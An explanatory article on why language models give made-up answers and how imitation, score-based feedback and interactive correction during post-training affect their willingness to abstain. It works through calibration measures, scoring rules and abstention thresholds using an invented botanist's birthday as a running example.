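# Teaching Language Models to Admit Ignorance: Imitation, Feedback and Interactive Correction Compared

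## Why models make up answers, and three ways to teach them not to

A language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They usually answer factual questions fluently and confidently, whether or not the model has reliably learned the answer. Researchers use the word hallucination for a made-up answer, meaning a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In many of these cases the model should have abstained, which means declining to answer, typically by saying "I don't know".

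In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best open models, for the first author's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Models have improved since, but they still can't answer many factual questions. On *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual recall, the most accurate model in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. On the rest, it could only give a wrong answer or admit ignorance.

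### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train these models in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, forum thread or piece of code, and predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that good prediction demands a lot of a model, which must be able to multiply, for example, to continue a worked multiplication correctly. The model also learns facts this way, since a model that has to continue thousands of biographies will predict better if it stores where each person was born.

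A base model does not always answer the question it is given. Goldberg (2023) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may answer, add several more questions, or remark that the question is important, because all of these follow questions in real text. Developers can get around this by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model continue the Assistant's part. One early version, described by Marks and colleagues, put fourteen sample conversations before each request. A more lasting remedy is post-training, which changes the model's parameters again to make helpful and accurate Assistant replies more probable and inaccurate or harmful ones less so. The three ways of teaching a model to admit ignorance are all part of post-training.

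### Why the prediction comes out as a date

Suppose a user asks a model for the birthday of Ivar Tennby, an invented minor Norwegian botanist, and that the date, 14 March, appears in one local history and nowhere else. In ordinary writing, the text after such a question nearly always contains a date, because people who don't know a botanist's birthday seldom publish anything saying so. Some date is therefore a more probable continuation than "I don't know", whether or not the model has learned the right one.

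Learning which date is correct is the harder part. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, contrasts birthdays with spelling. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns. An algorithm can learn to sort photographs of pets into cats and dogs, but no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. The training text also doesn't label statements as true or false.

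If the model has stored nothing about Tennby, its best prediction gives each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, which accurately reflects its uncertainty. But the system has to print something, so it draws one day at random from that distribution. The resulting sentence, "Ivar Tennby's birthday is 2 June", doesn't show that the model gave that date a probability of only about 1/365.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They use the Good–Turing estimate, which gauges how much a sample has missed from the share of items that appear in it exactly once. Applied to training text, it implies that a base model can be expected to make up answers at least as often as facts of that kind appear only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear a single time, the model can be expected to make up answers for at least 20% of birthdays. The bound assumes that the model fits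 its training text well. A program that always printed "I don't know" would never err, but it would predict text very badly, so pre-training steers models away from that behavior.

Real models can do worse than pick at random from an even spread of answers. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthdate. The models first learned which values, such as dates and cities, occur and how often. Their performance then plateaued at exactly the level of an ideal predictor that has no information about individuals, and the plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. After the plateau, the models began to attach particular facts to particular names, and at the same point they began to give confident wrong values for people who were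 not in the training data. The models had 44 million parameters and the biographies were artificial, so the timing may differ in a large system. The models' confidence about unseen people was too high, but it stayed below their confidence about people in the training data, which is encouraging because training could make use of that difference.

### Three routes, one birthday

**Imitation.** Someone writes the reply and the model learns to reproduce it. The usual name is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. For Tennby, a conscientious writer finds the local history and writes "14 March". Training then works just as in pre-training, by minimising

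−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where x is the question, yₜ is the reply's t-th token, y₍<t₎ is the part of the reply before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. The push is strongest on tokens the model found unlikely, which here means the date. Had the writer put "I don't know", the same formula would have pushed just as mechanically towards that. Nothing in it registers whether the model had the fact stored. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company of that name, cites a related finding by Gudibande and colleagues: a model that imitates a stronger one can pick up its style and confidence without its accuracy.

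In **feedback** training, the model generates its own reply and receives a score. In preference training, the score comes from people's judgements of which of two replies is better, either through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or the more direct method of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In correctness-reward training (known in the literature as RLVR), a program checks the reply against the known answer and gives, say, 1 for 14 March and 0 for anything else.

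A common algorithm for the second kind, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each score with the group's average. If the model blindly guesses eight dates for Tennby, all eight are wrong in about 98 groups out of 100. Every score then equals the average, and Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that learning stalls in such cases. In most of the other groups, one guess is right. It scores 1 against an average of 1/8, so training makes that lucky guess more probable and the seven other replies slightly less so. An "I don't know" among the eight would have scored 0, the same as a wrong date. A different scoring rule could rank abstaining above a wrong answer, but it can only reward abstentions that the model produces, and Goldberg warns that a model may never produce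 one unaided. Goldberg suggests beginning with a little imitation.

**Interactive correction.** The model again generates its own reply, "2 June", but now a teacher responds with what it should have said or why it was wrong. The teacher can be a person, a stronger model, or even the same model with extra information in view. There are several ways to turn the response into a change of parameters:

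- In on-policy distillation, the method in the Thinking Machines post, a stronger model reads the student's reply and rates every token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself.
- Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add a written comment to the conversation and let the model try again. They then use the second attempt to train the model's reply to the original question, with the comment removed.
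- Hübotter and colleagues skip the second attempt. The model re-evaluates its first reply with the feedback in view, and training lowers the probability of the tokens that now look wrong.

Removing the comment matters because when Song and colleagues rewarded the whole exchange instead, second attempts improved but first attempts hardly did. A model trained that way might readily retract its answer of 2 June and still invent a date for the next botanist it is asked about.

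What the teacher says also matters a good deal. The correction "It was 14 March" trains the model on a fact it had no means of producing, much as imitation would. "You have no reliable record of this man and should have said so" teaches the model about its knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer reliably and questions it can't. A stronger model that knows Tennby's birthday will tend to give the first kind of correction unless someone sets it up to give the second.

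### Whose answers, and how much the signal says

The three methods differ in whose answers the model trains on and in how much information the training signal carries. The model can train on a demonstrator's answers or on its own, and training on its own is called "on-policy". Thinking Machines explains both differences with chess. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but arise in positions a beginner rarely reaches. Learning from scores is like playing many games without a coach. The result reflects your own play, but you can't tell from it which move lost the game. Correction is like having a coach grade each of your own moves.

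| Route | Whose answer | What the signal says | For Tennby's birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The demonstrator's | A full answer | "14 March", or "I don't know" |
| Feedback | The model's own | A score or a preference | "2 June" earns 0 |
| Interactive correction | The model's own | A comment, a corrected answer or a grade for each token | "2 June" brings "you should have said you don't know" |

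An experiment that compares imitation with feedback changes both the source of the answers and the training signal, so it can't show which one caused the difference. Each can matter without the other. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, kept to imitation and varied only the source of the answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the worked solutions supplied with a set of school maths problems cut its accuracy from 92.5% to about 83%. Fine-tuning it on correct solutions it had generated itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. Hübotter and colleagues trained on the models' own answers throughout and varied the signal. On a set of competitive programming problems, models reached 41.2% when they learned from scores alone and 48.8% when they also learned from error messages and failed tests. These results come from maths and code, where a second try can usually produce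 a correct answer, and they may not carry over to Tennby, where the best available reply is an abstention.

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about which training method leads models to make up answers and which prevents it. Goldberg, retelling an argument by John Schulman of OpenAI, holds that imitation teaches a model to make things up. The people writing the demonstrations cannot tell what the model knows, so some demonstrations will train it to state facts it doesn't have, whereas training on scores penalises invention in the long run. A reader replied beneath the post that OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper had found fewer made-up answers after imitation than after RLHF. Xie and colleagues argue that imitation, by matching the frequencies in its data, favours calibration, which is agreement between confidence and accuracy (of answers given at 70% confidence, 70% are right). They say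 reward and preference training instead shift probability towards whatever scores well until the model is close to certain. In their tests on Qwen3-4B, imitation shrank the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO produced models about 3% more accurate than imitation did, but left them extremely overconfident. The disagreement arises partly because Goldberg is concerned with the answers a model gives, while the calibration studies examine the probabilities behind those answers, which can be quite well calibrated even in a model that still gives a made-up answer such as "2 June".

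Which training method gives the most useful confidence also depends on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of maths problems by imitation, by correctness reward and by token-level correction from a stronger model. They first measured how well each copy's confidence, before any reasoning, separated the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correction scored 0.64, imitation 0.53 and correctness reward 0.32, which is worse than chance. They then kept only the most confident tenth of each copy's finished solutions and took a vote among those. This raised the reward-trained copy's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered that of each of the other two by about five points.

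## Deciding what counts as honest uncertainty and how to score it

A trainer who wants a model to stop inventing birthdays must first decide what it should do instead. The model could abstain, or it could answer and add its stated confidence, as in "2 June, but I'm only 5% sure". Or the trainer could leave the replies unchanged and use token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Users don't see that figure, but a program can read it and withhold answers when it is low. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another, although people describe them all as a model "knowing what it doesn't know".

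The model's guess at Tennby's birthday had an appropriate token probability of 1/365. If the model then writes "2 June, 95% sure", its stated confidence is far too high, and it has also failed to abstain. If another model writes "2 June, though I'm less than 1% sure", its stated confidence is accurate, but the user still gets a made-up date and may copy it without the caveat. A model that abstained on every question about botanists would make up no birthdays, but it would also withhold the ones it had learned.

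Real models' decisions to abstain can also fail to match their stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, as stated in the prompt. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 51%. With a penalty of 10 or more, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%, so the model should have abstained on most questions. Its decisions matched its stated confidence 19% of the time.

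Token probability can also mislead because a model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "2 June" and "June 2nd". One way around this is to show the model its answer in a fresh chat, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability it gives to "yes". Researchers call this probability P(True).

### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten factual questions and states its confidence each time. It then gets the same questions again, with permission to abstain.

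| Question | Stated confidence | First answer | When free to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | answers |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | answers |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | answers |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | answers |
| 5 | 0.6 | right | answers |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | abstains |
| 7 | 0.6 | wrong | answers |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong | abstains |
| 9 | 0.2 | wrong | abstains |
| 10 | 0.2 | wrong | abstains |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy group by group. It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. This model is right on 75% of its 0.9 answers, 50% of its 0.6 answers and none of its 0.2 answers, so

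ECE = 0.4 × |0.9 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.5| + 0.2 × |0.2 − 0| = 0.14.

Ten answers are far too few for a reliable figure. Even if answers the model gives with 0.9 confidence were right 90% of the time in the long run, a group of four would contain at least one mistake about a third of the time.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, calculated without grouping the answers. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, the three right answers add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the two wrong ones add 0.36 each. The last two questions add 0.04 each. Dividing the total, 1.96, by the ten questions gives a Brier score of 0.196.

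AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The three right answers at 0.9 each score 4.5 out of 5 against the wrong answers, and the two at 0.6 each score 3, so AUROC is 19.5/25, or 0.78, compared with 0.5 for chance.

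The over-refusal rate uses the last column. The model abstained on four questions and had the right answer to one of them, number 6. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, divide by the number of abstentions, which gives 25%. Dividing by the five questions the model could answer gives 20%, so reports of the rate should state the denominator. A question also counts here as one the model "could answer" if it made a single lucky guess, and only repeated attempts can show whether it really can.

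Changing only the stated confidences on these ten answers shows how far the measures can disagree:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 0.14 | 0.196 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 on every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 when right, 0.98 when wrong | 0.495 | 0.48 | 1 |

A model that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A model that gives 0.98 to every wrong answer and 0.99 to every right one is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two scores would catch every error. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares methods of detecting made-up answers, found that the best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of only 0.527, while another had a poor ECE of 0.372 but a better AUROC of 0.638.

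Accuracy doesn't predict calibration either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models of the time on prediction-market questions. Their ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, with a threefold difference between models of similar accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) criticizes leaderboards for mostly ignoring calibration and calls for reporting ECE or Brier scores beside every accuracy figure.

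Measuring calibration would help, but it would not count made-up answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and still have a calibration error of zero. *Nature* published the paper, a version of the 2025 preprint, in April 2026.

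For training, a score also has to make honesty the best policy. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the standard definition: a scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected score is highest only when the stated confidence r equals the true chance p of being right. The Brier score passes. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

and r affects only the first term, which vanishes when r = p. Using the plain difference instead of its square would ruin this. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly stating 0.7, and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. ECE fails as a training score too, because a model can bring it to zero by quoting its overall accuracy on every question.

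### Why prediction produces errors even on clean data

The argument from facts that appear only once in the training text is a special case of a more general result. Kalai and colleagues start from a sorting task. Take the true statements of some kind, mix them half and half with randomly chosen false ones, and ask how well a language model can tell them apart. The model can do this without further training. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, the sorter labels the statement true. Otherwise it labels it false. For training text that contains no errors at all, they prove that

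error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text.

The proof considers the two errors the sorter can make. If it labels a false statement true, the model produces that statement with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the statement's share of the sorting task. If it labels a true statement false, the model has given that statement too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability goes to other statements below the cut-off, nearly all of them false.

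Pre-training keeps δ small. If the model gave the statements above the cut-off too much total probability, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training makes easy improvements like this. A small δ is a form of calibration, but it concerns the text a model generates, not the confidence it states.

Tennby's birthday shows how tight the bound can be. With 364 wrong dates, the cut-off is 1/364. The ignorant model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the sorter labels them all false. Half the task's examples are true, so the sorting error is 1/2. With δ at zero, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, and its actual rate is 364/365; both are about 99.7%. The bound doesn't force errors on a program that always prints "I don't know", because its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model which never makes things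 up should be badly calibrated in this sense. Since post-training can teach a model to abstain, OpenAI rejects the claim that made-up answers are inevitable.

Language models can also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. In the preprint from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a similar weakness leads models to invent book and article references, since many real references appear repeatedly in the training text.

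### Why ordinary tests reward a guess

Post-training could remove many of these errors, but developers judge the result with tests that usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On such a test, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and an abstention scores 0. Some answer always has a nonzero chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its marking guide still allowed an abstention to score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

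They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate, but if right answers earned one point and wrong answers lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often.

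OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause made-up answers. But developers use them to choose data, training methods and which model to release, and a method that cuts errors but lowers accuracy looks like a step backwards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, without separating them empirically. The criticism is fair, because the proof shows that guessing scores better on average than abstaining under 0–1 scoring, but it can't show how many of a given model's errors the scoring caused.

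### Putting a price on a wrong answer

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. They call such questions "open rubric". A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering pays if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces the left side to p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t.

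At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. The preprint misprints it as 2, which anyone copying its prompt should correct. If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If the chance is 0.9, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

A simpler scheme gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds r when p > (1 + r)/2. Setting r to 2t − 1 therefore puts the threshold at any chosen t. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common choice r = 0 fixes the threshold at 0.5, however hard the questions are.

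| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer, if abstaining earns 0 | Value of r, if a wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 |

The exact threshold hardly matters for pure guesses, since a penalty of one hundredth of a point is enough to make "I don't know" the better reply about Tennby. It does matter for half-known facts, where the rule works only if the model estimates p well. On the ten invented answers at t = 0.75, a model that followed its stated confidence would answer only the first four questions. It would gain 3 points for the three right answers and lose 3 for the wrong one, scoring no better than if it had abstained on every question, because its "90%" answers are right only 75% of the time.

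Thresholds and proper scoring rules are closely related. Wu and colleagues suppose that a model states a confidence c and that a program answers whenever c is at least t and abstains otherwise. A right answer scores +1, an abstention 2t − 1, and a wrong answer −1. They then average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 2cy − c², which equals y − (c − y)², or one point for being right minus the Brier penalty. A trainer who can't settle on one threshold can therefore reward stated confidence with a Brier score and choose a threshold later.

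### What the trainer has to decide

The threshold t should depend on how much good a right answer does and how much harm a wrong one does. If a right answer is worth B more than an abstention, and a wrong answer is worth W less, the model should answer when pB > (1 − p)W, where p is the probability that it is right, so t = W/(W + B). In a pub-quiz app, a wrong guess might do a third as much harm as a right one does good, which gives t = 0.25. If a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, t = 0.95. Over-refusal loses the user B each time the model withholds a right answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift, where an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate.

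The trainer also has to choose between building in one threshold and stating it in the prompt. A model that isn't told the threshold can't be best at every setting unless it is always right, but one that is told could in principle serve both the quiz and the lift. Errors count for more, however, as the threshold t rises. A model that never abstains falls 1/(1 − t) times as far short of a perfect score as it would under 0–1 scoring, which is ten times as far at t = 0.9. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies how many more training examples a learner needs as a result, and when abstaining reduces the number.

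Scoring also requires a definition of abstention. "Some time in spring, I think" is neither a date nor an "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division into right, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple. The definition can change results considerably. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, identified abstentions in two ways, by having a language model judge the whole reply and by searching the first sentence for an abstaining phrase. For one open model, the choice of method alone changed the average score by about 0.27 points at t = 0.75.

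### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The *Nature* version adds an experiment that the preprint lacked. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models under ordinary scoring, from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised all four scores, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that improves scores on open-rubric tests.

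All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, each would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 by abstaining on every question.

Moon's results are stronger evidence against the idea that a prompt can set the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the value of t.

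Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this, because Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. A developer who saw only the jump to 91% would have taken it for success. Training with the threshold in the prompt may not fix the problem either, since Wu and colleagues found in early trials that refusals stayed insensitive to it.

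Other evidence suggests that confidence does influence abstention, even if the stated threshold doesn't. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) modelled GPT-4o's chance of abstaining as a function of its confidence and the question's difficulty, and estimated the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. A model can have such an internal threshold and still fail to adjust it when told to. Moon cites a related result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

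A program can instead apply the threshold to the model's confidence. When Wang and colleagues did this with stated confidence, every model's score improved at high penalties, but the models were so overconfident that they all still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Moon corrected P(True) against known answers before applying the threshold, and at t = 0.5 this beat the "I abstain" instruction. But a correction fitted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75. Using a program ensures that the decision to abstain responds to the threshold, but the trainer still needs confidence that is calibrated on the questions users will ask.

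Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a different objection, that the remedy would spoil the user's experience. The same article, as it appeared in Stuff, adds that weighing uncertainty takes more computing than guessing, so business incentives favour quick, overconfident replies. But a company that fears too many refusals can set the threshold low and still discourage blind guesses. OpenAI replies that calibration takes much less computing than accuracy, since a small model that knows no Māori can simply admit this when asked a question in Māori. That is persuasive for complete ignorance, but half-known facts do require extra computing. The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment needed two answers and a comparison for every question.

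Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Even if a model followed stated thresholds perfectly, the developer would still have to choose a default for the user who just asks when Tennby was born.

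## Does copying human answers teach a model to bluff?

A model's default reply to a question like that depends heavily on the example answers it copied in post-training. In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that copying can itself teach a model to make things up, and Goldberg wrote the argument out in full. Two works had found the same weakness earlier from a more theoretical side: Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, and Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*. The combined argument has four premises:

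1. The person who writes an example answer draws on knowledge that the model may lack.
2. The trainer can't see which answers the model lacks.
3. Training on those answers teaches a general habit of inventing, which spreads to other questions.
4. Only scores on the model's own answers can correct the habit.

According to a report of the talk by The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman pictures a pre-trained model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model how to use it. If a training example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains that fact, the model learns to output what it has stored. If another example gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain that title, the model learns to produce a title it hasn't stored.

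Goldberg adds that the model could memorise the new question and answer, which would do no harm. But trainers want a model to generalise from its examples, and a model that generalises from this one learns to answer whether or not it knows the fact. The same thing happens when a stronger model writes the examples, because the stronger model has stored different facts from the model that copies it.

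### A guess in a confident voice

Gao's version explains why the invented answer sounds so sure. Call the question x, the reply y, and the date that the demonstrator has looked up z. A model that can't see z, but predicts replies as well as possible, gives each reply the probability

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x, z).

Sampling a reply from this distribution is equivalent to sampling a date from the model's own guesses, then writing what a demonstrator who had seen that date would write. A demonstrator with a local history to consult writes "Ivar Tennby's birthday is 14 March" without hedging, because the book leaves no doubt. The model samples one of its 365 roughly equally likely guesses and writes "Ivar Tennby's birthday is 2 June", copying the demonstrator's confident tone without having the book that justified it.

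The model also copies how often demonstrators admit ignorance. Suppose the demonstrators know 90 of 100 botanists' birthdays and write "I don't know" for the other ten, while the model has learned only 40. If their gaps are unrelated to the model's, the model can't predict which ten questions stumped them, so it imitates them best by abstaining about a tenth of the time on every question. It will then make up dates for about 54 of the 60 birthdays it hasn't learned, and abstain on about four of the 40 it has. In practice the gaps overlap, because obscure botanists are obscure to everyone, so a real model should do somewhat better. Gao considers the opposite mismatch less dangerous. A model with more knowledge than its demonstrators learns to act as if it had less, which wastes effort and may lead people to underestimate it.

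Imitation can still get the probabilities right, because its training formula is a proper scoring rule for predicting the demonstrator's reply. In the example, an ideal imitator accurately forecasts what a demonstrator would write, giving "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each date about 0.25%. If demonstrators are nearly always right, the probability of a particular date is also a good estimate of its chance of being correct, and a program could use it to decide whether to withhold the answer. This is how Xie and colleagues could find that imitation improved calibration while Gao, who is judging the text the model produces, calls it miscalibrated. The probabilities also reflect demonstrators' errors, so if 70% of demonstrators share a misconception, a well-calibrated imitator gives that misconception a probability of 70%.

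Differences in skill can cause trouble too, not just missing facts. If demonstrators are good at mental arithmetic and rarely use a calculator, a model that is bad at mental arithmetic will learn to use one just as rarely. A trainer could try to put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but people rely on a lot of unstated knowledge when they answer a question. Gao's main worry is that nothing alerts the trainer to an omission.

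### Taking its own guess as evidence

Once the model has printed an invented date, the date becomes part of the text it continues. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the danger with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model itself has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it reasonably picks a box at random. But because every opened box in its records held a prize, it then predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half.

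The error comes from treating the model's own choice as if the expert had made it. Unlike a random choice, an expert's choice gives information about the boxes. In the notation of causal inference, the model uses P(prize | a), which is 1, when it should use P(prize | do(a)), which is 1/2. The "do" marks an action imposed from outside, which is not evidence of the circumstances before it.

A user might then ask for Tennby's star sign. People who wrote "2 June" in the training text generally had a reason to, so the model answers "Gemini" with far more confidence than it had in the date.

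Ortega and colleagues also simulated a player facing five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the rest 25%. The player imitated an expert who knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time. When the player counted its own past choices as the expert's, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly on the best machine in all three. This is a toy example, and they did not test a language model. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals what the expert knew, as it would if the user had pasted in the page from the local history.

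### What new facts do to old ones

Neither theory shows that training on Tennby's birthday affects answers about anyone else. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested for such an effect in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took questions about people, places and organisations from a public database and put each one to the model 170 times, using ten prompts. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted the rest into three grades by how reliably the model answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on questions in none of the sets.

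The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples were nearly harmless, and removing them made little difference. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and accuracy had fallen further the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple equation fits the results well:

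accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Each extra tenth of the set that consisted of newly learned facts therefore went with a loss of about 0.8 percentage points. The damage also reached seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, although there the coefficient on u was only −3.0. Learning where an unfamiliar town is, for example, can make a model worse at naming the founder of a company.

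Gekhman and colleagues also trained copies on a single grade of fact each:

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on well-known facts, best stopping point | Same, after 50 passes | Accuracy on all test questions, best stopping point | Same, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Rarely | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
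| Never | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After long training on unknown facts alone (bottom row), the model got wrong 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly under every prompt. The best training set contained half-known facts, which seem to teach a model to retrieve things it has stored only weakly.

These results support less of the third premise than people usually think. They show that learning new facts damages the recall of old ones, but not that it makes the model more willing to answer, because every training question came with an answer and the model had no examples of abstaining to imitate. The copy of the model trained only on facts it already knew perfectly was right on just 0.6% of the unknown test questions. Removing unfamiliar facts from the demonstrations therefore protects the model's recall without teaching it to say when it doesn't know.

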